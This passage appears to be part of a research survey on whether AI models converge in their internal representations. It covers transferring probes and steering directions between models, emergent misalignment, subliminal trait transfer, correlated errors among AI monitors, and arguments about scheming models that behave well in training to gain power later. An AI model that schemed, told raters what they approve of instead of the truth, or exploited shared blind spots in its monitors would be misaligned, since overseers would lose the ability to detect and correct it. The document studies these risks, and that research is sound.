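One of their side results is a concern for everyone in the dispute, because it shows that a preprocessing choice few readers would notice can decide whether larger models appear to converge. Huh and colleagues cap extreme activations before comparing models. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, leaving out this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. It also changed the trend in neighbour overlap, the score whose trend had survived calibration, from 0.84 to −0.92. The reversal may be unusual, since this is one model family at one depth,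 and Herbst and colleagues found a rising trend without describing any such step.

They reply to Koepke and colleagues that keeping *k* fixed while enlarging the set makes the test finer, since the tenth-nearest image is then much closer. Koepke and colleagues make the same point. Shi and colleagues found that as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap at *k* = 10 between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about 91%. At the typical rates they found, overlap would fall by about 58% over the same range for pairs of vision models, and by about 4% for language models that differed only in their random starting weights.

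Shi and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, what these rates mean. If two models agree at short range apart from a local change of scale, overlap at a fixed *k* should rise towards 1 as the set grows. If they stretch small regions differently but smoothly, overlap should level off between 0 and 1. If one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, overlap should fall to 0. The results for vision and language fit the last case, which supports Koepke and colleagues' view that the two kinds of model organise detail differently.

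A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so two models' trees overlap whenever the models share nearest neighbours. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, such links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, which explains why You and colleagues found that tree overlap and neighbour overlap rose together. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, also matched more often than expected by chance in nearly every pair. The models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that it grows with model size.

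They also tested whether vision and language models might rank all distances in the same order and differ only in the spacing between them. After a linear adjustment, allowing any order-preserving change explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference. The models therefore differ in which distances are longer, as well as in how long they are.

The table lists the main claims in the dispute with the best reply to each.

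| Claim | Measure | Result | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues: better language models represent the world more as vision models do | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10, 1,024 images | Rises with language ability, to 0.16 | The ten nearest of 1,024 images show only broad agreement |
| Gröger and colleagues: only neighbourhoods converge | Calibrated scores, 204 pairs | Correlation with ability falls to 0.45 for CKA, stays near 0.85 for overlap | Calibrating the best layer can hide a real trend in CKA |
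| Koepke and colleagues: the shared structure is coarse | Neighbour overlap, up to 15 million images | Falls from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10, level at 1% of the set | A larger set makes the test finer, and 0.008 is still far above chance |
| Koepke and colleagues: agreement has levelled off | Old trend applied to newer models | Fails on knowledge and reasoning tests | With careful captions, overlap still follows ability across old and new models |
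| Koepke and colleagues: the two kinds of model organise the same images differently | ImageNet, compared with two vision models | 83–92% of the ceiling in CKA, 51–58% in RSA | One model wrote all the descriptions, and may have left out what vision models use |
| You and colleagues: relations converge across the whole dataset, distances much less | Spanning trees and weighted links | Trees follow neighbour overlap, and 5–6% of agreement remains at *τ* = 0.01 | About 88% of shared tree links join nearest neighbours |
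| Shi and colleagues: the studies conflict because their tests differ in strength | Ordering of exact tests | CKA is above neighbour overlap | Real models agree only partly, and partial scores needn't follow the ordering |

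## Can findings about one model's internals be carried to another?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its weights and hidden layers. The work is slow and developers keep replacing the models, so it matters whether a finding about one model holds for the next. Simple findings often carry over. A direction that detects or controls a concept in one language model often works in another of similar design, if researchers fit a linear map between the two models' activations on the right kind of text. There is much less evidence that a complete list of features, or an account of how a model computes its answers, carries over.

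### Features, circuits and geometry

The best-known case for expecting findings to carry over is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image networks by a team at OpenAI. It makes three claims, which the team calls speculative: that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its layers, that weights connect features into circuits that carry out small computations, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The third claim is known as universality.

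"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, as its clearest example of a feature shared across models. The paper reports curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, and a few such low-level features in networks trained on scene photographs instead of ImageNet. It also traces the circuit in one network, where earlier curve detectors at a similar angle excite the neuron and those at the opposite angle inhibit it.

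Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to nearly the same pictures but encode different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies. A proper test would identify several features in many models and check whether the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

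Huh and colleagues describe a convergence of kernels, which is a different claim from universality. Two models whose representations differ only by a rotation have the same kernel, even if none of their neurons match. Models can also have the same features but connect them through different circuits. Evidence that models share one of these things therefore doesn't establish that they share the others.

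### Matching neurons

Early studies looked for matching neurons. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched eight vision models for neurons that responded to the same parts of the same images. The models included classifiers, image generators and networks trained without labels. The researchers found matching neurons across all these types and named them Rosetta neurons.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons were usually easy to interpret, so looking for matches may be a good way to find neurons worth studying.

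The models could have many features in common despite the low percentage. Olah and colleagues found that one image network has a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and think it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Another network could spread the same feature over different neurons, and a search for matching neurons would miss it.

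### One task, several circuits

Circuits are easiest to compare in small networks trained on a mathematical task, where researchers can work out the whole computation. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 10 plus 5 is 3.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks learn at least two algorithms for this task. Both place the numbers around circles. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, using identities such as

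cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. On a clock face, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 7 and 11 all add up to 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the straight line through 3 and 9. The network can read the answer from which line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. The network handles these cases by combining several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

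Small changes to the architecture or training settings determined which of two addition algorithms a network learned, and some networks ran both at once. The two circuits may be less different than they seem, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues. But finding that a network represents numbers in a circle doesn't by itself show how it adds them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents months in a circle but doesn't use that circle for addition.

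In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues studied a broader family of tasks, in which networks learned to combine members of a mathematical group, such as the different ways of shuffling five cards. They concluded that all the networks used one general method, which assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for performing one shuffle after the other. Several sets of matrices work, and networks with different random starting weights varied in which sets they learned and in what order.

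Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on the same kind of task and reported a different algorithm, based on subgroups of the shuffles. If researchers can disagree about how a tiny network does one well-defined task, it will be hard to establish that two large language models share a circuit. These results also suggest that researchers may be able to predict which circuits could solve a task, but not which one a particular model has learned.

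### Comparing learned dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders partly avoid the problem of superposition because they look for directions instead of neurons, but the features they find can depend on their random starting weights. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only these weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. The overlap varied with the type of autoencoder, but they saw the problem in three language models. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to break up a model's representations, not a definitive list of the features the model uses.

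A failed match is weak evidence that two models differ, because autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. Suppose autoencoders trained on two different models share 25% of their features, while two trained on a single model share only 30%. Most of the mismatch could then come from variation between training runs. A study that compares models this way should therefore report the overlap between repeated runs on each model, as a ceiling on the overlap to expect between models. A successful match is more informative, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to coincide by chance.

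Another approach is to transfer a whole autoencoder to the new model instead of training a second one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with small and large models from the same family. They fitted one linear map from the small model's representations to the large model's, and another in the opposite direction. The small model's autoencoder can then be used on the large model by mapping a large-model representation into the small model's space, finding its features and mapping the reconstruction back. Both maps can be merged into the autoencoder's weights to give an autoencoder for the large model.

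The carried autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the large model. This is partly unavoidable, because everything has to pass through the small model's representation, which has fewer dimensions. Still, training an autoencoder for a 160-million-parameter model from a carried one took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the maps. Since the models in each family had the same training data, these results are weak evidence about models from different developers.

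In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) started with an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose features already had written descriptions. They used half a million text samples to fit maps between those features and the neurons or directions of models from other families (GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama). A researcher can then pick a description and search the new model for the neurons that match it best. A search for chess terms in three versions of Llama found neurons that responded to chess moves, chess software and commentary on games.

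These examples are encouraging, but a search of this kind always returns a best match, even if the new model has no such feature. The descriptions also came from an automated method, so any mistakes in them carry over. The search starts from one autoencoder, so it depends on which features that autoencoder found.

### Detecting and steering need different maps

Researchers often want one direction instead of a whole dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a representation. It usually computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a representation to change what the model does.

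Probes and steering directions are both vectors, but converting them from one model to another takes different rules. Suppose model B has the same representation as model A except that its first coordinate is doubled. Adding (1, 1) to a representation in A corresponds to adding (2, 1) in B. But a probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (½, 1) in B to give the same score, because the first coordinate is now twice as large. In general, if *M* is the linear map from A to B and *N* is the map back, a steering direction *δ* becomes *Mδ*, and a probe *w* becomes *N*<sup>T</sup>*w*. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation.

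Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used these rules to carry directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and compared each carried direction with the target model's own. To compare steering directions fairly, they scaled each one to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

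Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. Carried steering directions had 44% to 93% of the native effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. By criteria the researchers set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. The probes also had an advantage in the scoring, because the native probes were close to perfect and the scale compresses differences near the top. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, still more than the steering directions in nine of 12 comparisons.

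The same study shows why probes need testing before they are used for steering. In each model, steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the average representations of true and false answers. A probe can rely on any feature that correlates with truth, including features that have little effect on the model's answers.

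### What the map has to cover

The maps in that study fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral texts, which could explain some of the lost steering effect. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how much the choice of texts matters. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried three tools between them:

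- a direction that makes a model refuse requests, computed from its average representations of harmful and harmless instructions
- a direction that scores candidate answers by how likely they are to be correct
- a probe that tells positive reviews from negative ones.

They fitted each map on unlabeled texts and measured recovery as the effect of the carried tool divided by the effect of the target's own tool. For example, if the target's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 50% and the carried one raises them to 27%, recovery is 54%. They left out targets where the target's own tool didn't work.

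| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered | Correctness recovered, ARC | Correctness recovered, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus texts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, with the added texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

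The target's own sentiment probe was 89.5% accurate. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the successes weren't just a result of disturbing the model.

Model size and family mattered little once the map was fitted on suitable texts. A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked in the 70-billion-parameter version with 101% recovery, and one from the larger model worked in the smaller with 96%. For refusal, it was enough to add 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions used to fit the map.

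The low ARC figure shows how closely the texts used to fit the map must match those the direction applies to. The ordinary questions used to fit the map already included 600 from ARC, a set of science questions. But the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, and none of the fitting texts included answers.

A short calculation explains this pattern. The researchers fitted each map by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Suppose that one model's representation really is a linear function of the other's. The fitted map then shrinks each main direction of variation in the source by the factor

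*s*/(*s* + *λ*),

where *s* measures how much the texts vary in that direction and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If *s* is 99 times *λ*, the map keeps 99% of that part of the tool. If *s* is a ninth of *λ*, it keeps only 10%. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score as the length of the tool after this shrinking divided by its original length. A tool split equally between the two directions in this example would score 0.70. The score needs no labels, and it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs.

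The 102% figure is a practical success, but the 54% figure is better evidence that the models share geometry. A map fitted on data that includes harmful and harmless prompts can learn how the target separates them from the target's own representations, so the source has to supply little more than a consistent direction that also separates them. A map fitted only on ordinary questions lacks that information, so it can work only if the relation between the models on those questions also holds for harmful requests.

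Transferring a tool such as a probe to another model may also save less work than it seems to. The labels describe the texts and don't depend on the model, so anyone who still has the labelled examples can build the probe directly in the new model. Transfer is most useful when those examples are unavailable or the tool was hard to find.

Other studies have had less success. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed in 2026 that carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families, but random directions changed the models' behaviour about as much. Agarwal, also in 2026, tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), carried directions worked in 71.0% of cases, the models' own directions in 68.0% and a baseline in 65.7%. The carried directions' advantage wasn't statistically significant. A test can't show much about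 transfer when the baseline does almost as well as the model's own directions. Both results are a reason to include random directions as a control.

### Directions that produce words

Murphy and Brostow, who carried word directions between language models and image classifiers, also compared language models with each other. They measured how similarly 23 models from five families arrange the directions that promote 1,456 words, using a form of CKA that corrects for the number of words.

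Average agreement between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 near the end. Some of this agreement comes from the vectors that models use to score words at the output, which had an agreement of 0.64 by themselves. Agreement also rose with model size, but only up to about a billion parameters, so these directions provide no evidence that convergence continues in larger models.

The researchers then tested whether steering has the same side effects in different models. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and by more than "carburetor". They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the steering directions for 300 others. Near the output, the carried directions' side effects on about 2,500 words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the target model's own directions, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map.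 A rotation therefore carries most of what a linear map can between these models. This is stronger evidence of shared geometry than the success of a general linear map would be, because a rotation cannot stretch the space to improve the fit.

Transfer was much weaker between language models and the image classifiers, where carried directions had 20% to 23% of the effect of the target model's own directions.

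### Does architecture matter?

Nearly all the language models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. The finding that model family matters little may therefore not apply to other designs.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small nonlinear networks to map one model's representation of a question to another's, then checked whether the result was closest to the right question among 20. Accuracy was 45% to 50% between three decoder-only models. It was 5%, the same as guessing, from one of them to FLAN-T5, which has a different design with an encoder that reads the whole text at once.

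A harder test replaced the target model's representation of a short prompt with the mapped representation of a question, then let the target generate text. When mapping from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the text matched the right question in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when the study inserted the wrong question. The two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target showed no effect, although their maps had done as well or better on the first test. The successful transfers carried little more than a topic; for example, a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

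This is weak evidence that architecture is the cause, because FLAN-T5 also differs from the other models in its training, each pair had only 30 trials in the harder test, and the one positive result barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047). These results do show that a map can identify the right representation and still fail to change the target model's behavior.

### Moving to a new model

A researcher who moves from one decoder-only language model to another can reasonably expect a concept with a clear direction in the old model to have one in the new model, and can expect to locate it roughly with a linear map. They shouldn't expect individual neurons to correspond, or assume that the two models use the same algorithm because they have the same features or give the same answers.

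The carried direction still needs testing in the new model. The texts used to build the map should resemble those the tool will be used on, including their format, and the coverage score can reveal a problem before anyone collects labels. Researchers can then use a small labelled set to compare the carried direction with the new model's own direction and with random directions of the same length. Detection and steering need separate tests, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

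Removing a concept needs particular care because a direction that works well at one depth may be slightly wrong at others. Armstrong and colleagues recovered 82% of the native effect when they used a single carried direction to remove refusal from every layer. When they fitted a map for each layer and removed a different direction from each one, they recovered 101%.

Features that only the new model has are the hardest to check for. Every method here starts from something researchers found in the old model, so none can reveal them. This limitation matters most when the new model is larger or more capable. Finding these features requires studying the new model directly.

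## What would convergence mean for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If capable models reliably learn the concepts people use, part of this problem gets easier, because researchers could look for a concept such as honesty inside a model instead of defining it. But a model can have a concept without acting on it. Models that resemble each other also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less useful for checking one another.

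### Natural abstractions

The hope that AI systems will share our concepts is older than the platonic representation hypothesis. In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect what happens far away from it. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all you need to know about it to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that these summaries are the concepts people use (such as "tree" or "car"), and that many kinds of learner will settle on roughly the same ones.

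Huh and colleagues make a claim about how models' kernels change as the models improve, while Wentworth's claim is about which variables a learner, human or network, keeps track of. Two models could both track the temperature of a gas but have very different kernels, because temperature accounts for much more of the variation in one model's representations than in the other's. Models could also converge on a kernel whose main directions match no human concept.

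*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. In the simplest case, two agents assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations. The first agent has a variable *A* that accounts for everything the observations have in common, so they are independent once we fix *A*. The second agent has a variable *B* that can be worked out from either observation alone. Once we fix *A*, the two observations are independent but still always give the same value of *B*. This is possible only if *B* can't vary, so *A* determines *B*.

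The bias of a bent coin nearly meets both conditions. Given the bias, the first thousand tosses are independent of the next thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias well. The estimates aren't exact, but the theorems allow for small errors.

The theorems don't show that learners will form variables like these, and *Natural Latents* acknowledges that there are still no guarantees of convergence. *Natural Abstractions*, an essay that formalises some of Wentworth's proofs, also questions how relevant the work is to alignment. Some human concepts seem less natural than others. The concept of justice depends partly on people's social instincts and history, which another kind of learner needn't share, while the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are.

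The hypothesis may matter little for today's chatbots, because they learn from text that people wrote and have to model human concepts, natural or not, to predict that text. It matters more for systems that learn mainly from simulations or scientific measurements.

### From having a concept to acting on it

The hopeful argument for alignment goes roughly like this:

1. Capable learners tend to form concepts of the things people care about.
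2. Researchers can find these concepts inside a model.
3. Developers can then make the model's goals refer to the right concepts, or at least check whether they do.

The first two steps have some support, since directions for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal often carry over between language models. The third is much weaker, because a model can represent a value without acting on it. A fraudster has to understand what his victims want, and a model that predicts text has to represent honesty to predict both honest and dishonest speakers. Even a direction that detects truth well may have little influence on a model's output, as Sadeghi and Becker found when they steered with their best truthfulness probes.

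Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that the same gap exists between models. They gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and used CKA to compare the representations of 14 of the models.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
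| Layers before a probe can predict whether the answer will be right | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

In one study, researchers concluded that models read problems in similar ways but solve them differently. They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and the probe's predictions for other models were right 66% of the time. Yet removing the information the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of a model's answers.

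This is weak evidence that the models reason differently. The probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 62.9% of the time. On mathematics the pattern reversed, with more agreement on the problems that most models solved. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.274. Two models can also give identical answers from last layers that differ by a stretch, so a low CKA near the output doesn't imply different reasoning.

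The results are better evidence against the opposite inference, that models with similar representations must reason alike. Pairs of models had higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). The untrained models' high score also suggests that much of the measured similarity doesn't come from learning.

Even if a model acts on its version of a human concept, that version might match ours only coarsely, just as vision and language models agree much better about broad categories than about fine distinctions. Small mismatches matter more when a system searches for the best option. Suppose a system rates a million plans by how good they are for people, and its ratings are accurate for all but 1,000. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misjudged. But if the system greatly overrates even a few of those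 1,000 plans, the plan with the highest rating will probably be one of them. High average similarity over ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that a system will avoid such errors.

### Shared causes of bad behaviour

Alignment researchers would also benefit if bad behaviour had the same internal signs in different models. The best case to study so far has been emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics too. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar directions behind this behaviour in separately fine-tuned models, and used a direction from one model to suppress the behaviour in another.

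*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tests whether the same parts of the network are responsible for emergent misalignment in different fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's representation in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random selections of five heads would almost never have even one in common.

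They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated misaligned.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the effect was large for two of the three copies. It shows that different bad training data can act through the same components. It doesn't show that separately trained models converge, because all three copies started from the same weights and could have inherited those heads' roles. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would behave on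 particular questions afterwards.

There may also be several kinds of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight types of bad behaviour in eight open models, using 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed, so a monitor built around one shared direction might miss some of them.

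### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some of what shapes a model's behaviour seems to be specific to its own weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers often acquired the preference, although the data never mentioned animals. This effect, which the researchers called subliminal learning, largely required teacher and student to start from the same model.

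They gave a theoretical reason, which is easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose the student has the starting weights *θ* and the teacher has *θ* + *d*, where *d* is a small change that includes the preference. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*, where *η* is a positive step size. The inner product of this step with *d* is

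*η*‖*Jd*‖<sup>2</sup>,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even when the inputs have nothing to do with animals. If the student starts from other weights, its *J* is different and the argument fails.

Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences using small Pythia language models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how many students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control student did. The last column gives those students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

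| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

A few students gained much more, up to 61 points when both factors differed. But many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

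Tests on larger models from different families also found weak transfer or none. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. It then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Skills may also transfer poorly between families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron student didn't improve.

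The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they trained only a small adapter added to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, so the adapter isn't essential. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference mostly disappeared when the student's background instructions differed between training and testing.

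Different models pass on preferences more readily when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for the next word. Tang and colleagues saw this in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include animal names even where the text has none. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely words, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

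These results are consistent with models sharing many concepts but not the accidental links between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes something similar, treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers. Two models could represent cats and numbers in much the same way, but a preference for cats could affect their choice of numbers differently. Similarity scores on ordinary inputs would probably miss this difference. Generating training data with a model from another family therefore reduces the risk of passing on a hidden trait but doesn't rule it out.

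### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade or monitor another. This works best if the two have different weaknesses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.09, or about 4.8%, so the second monitor catches only about half of what the first misses.

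That figure is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better. Six such models were equivalent to only 1.88 independent judges. Adding five open models, which were less accurate but made different mistakes, raised the equivalent to 3.83. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

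Measuring shared mistakes takes some care, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The term *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If both models give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on average and each question has three wrong options, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.2<sup>2</sup>/3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a CAPA of about 0.28, compared with 0 for independent models.

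Goel and colleagues report three results:

- Nine judge models graded 39 others without seeing the right answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA. After controlling for the graded models' real accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.
- Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less alike (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.
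- Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

The last result has independent support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers. Some of these answers could be correct but marked wrong by a faulty answer key, and good models would tend to agree on those, but that seems unlikely to explain the judges' bias.

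Neither study compared the models' representations, so neither shows that similar representations cause the shared mistakes. Shared training data could produce both. Whatever the cause, greater similarity between models makes it easier for researchers to reuse interpretability tools, but it also makes one model less useful for checking another.

### Does training favour simple goals?

Simplicity bias also appears in arguments about which goals a model will acquire. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. The worry is that a model whose goal is to be honest and helpful will behave well in training, but so will a model with almost any other long-term goal if it predicts that misbehaving would get it retrained.

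Carlsmith describes two arguments for expecting models to scheme. The counting argument is that far more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. The simplicity argument is that the intended goal is fairly specific, while a schemer can have any of a huge range of goals, including very simple ones. If training favours simplicity, it might produce a model with one of those simple goals.

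He doesn't treat either as conclusive, and he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained by standard methods. He suspects the advantage in simplicity is small, because a capable model already has the relevant concepts and only has to point to one of them. If it has a million concepts, a pointer takes about 20 bits at most. Schemers also have a disadvantage, because they have to keep working out that good behaviour serves their purpose. But even a small advantage in simplicity could matter, because if probability halves with each extra bit, a goal that takes ten fewer bits is about 1,000 times as likely.

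In a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks can't generalise, because nearly all the functions that fit the training examples fail on new ones. But trained networks do generalise, so we can't conclude anything from counting possibilities unless we know how likely training is to reach each one.

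This is a strong objection to counting goals as if they were equally likely. It is weaker against counting settings of the weights. Simple functions take up far more of those settings than complex ones, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise. But someone would still have to show that schemers take up more settings than sincere models do, and nobody has measured this.

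Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network stores its goal in a separate place that training could fill with something simple. They see goals as a way of describing a network's overall behaviour. If they're right, the relevant measure is the complexity of everything the network does, not the length of its goal's description. Carlsmith's argument is more persuasive for systems that plan explicitly towards an objective than for systems that mostly follow learned habits.

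The evidence on simplicity bias supports Belrose and Pope in one respect, because it shows that training strongly favors some of the functions that fit the data over others. But it can't show which goals those functions would amount to. The measurements come mostly from tiny yes-or-no functions and image classifiers, whose complexity researchers can estimate, and nobody knows how to estimate the complexity of goals like "be honest" or "gain influence". The strength of the bias also depends on the architecture, and the function a network learns most easily may not be the one with the shortest description.

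The experiments on shortcut learning suggest a more ordinary risk than scheming. A model may learn to say what the rater will approve of instead of what is true, if that is easier to learn and the two nearly always agree in training. Researchers can test for this by training models on data that fits two goals equally well, then giving them cases where the goals conflict. Repeating the test across architectures and model sizes would show whether different models learn the same goal, which researchers can't determine by comparing the models' representations.
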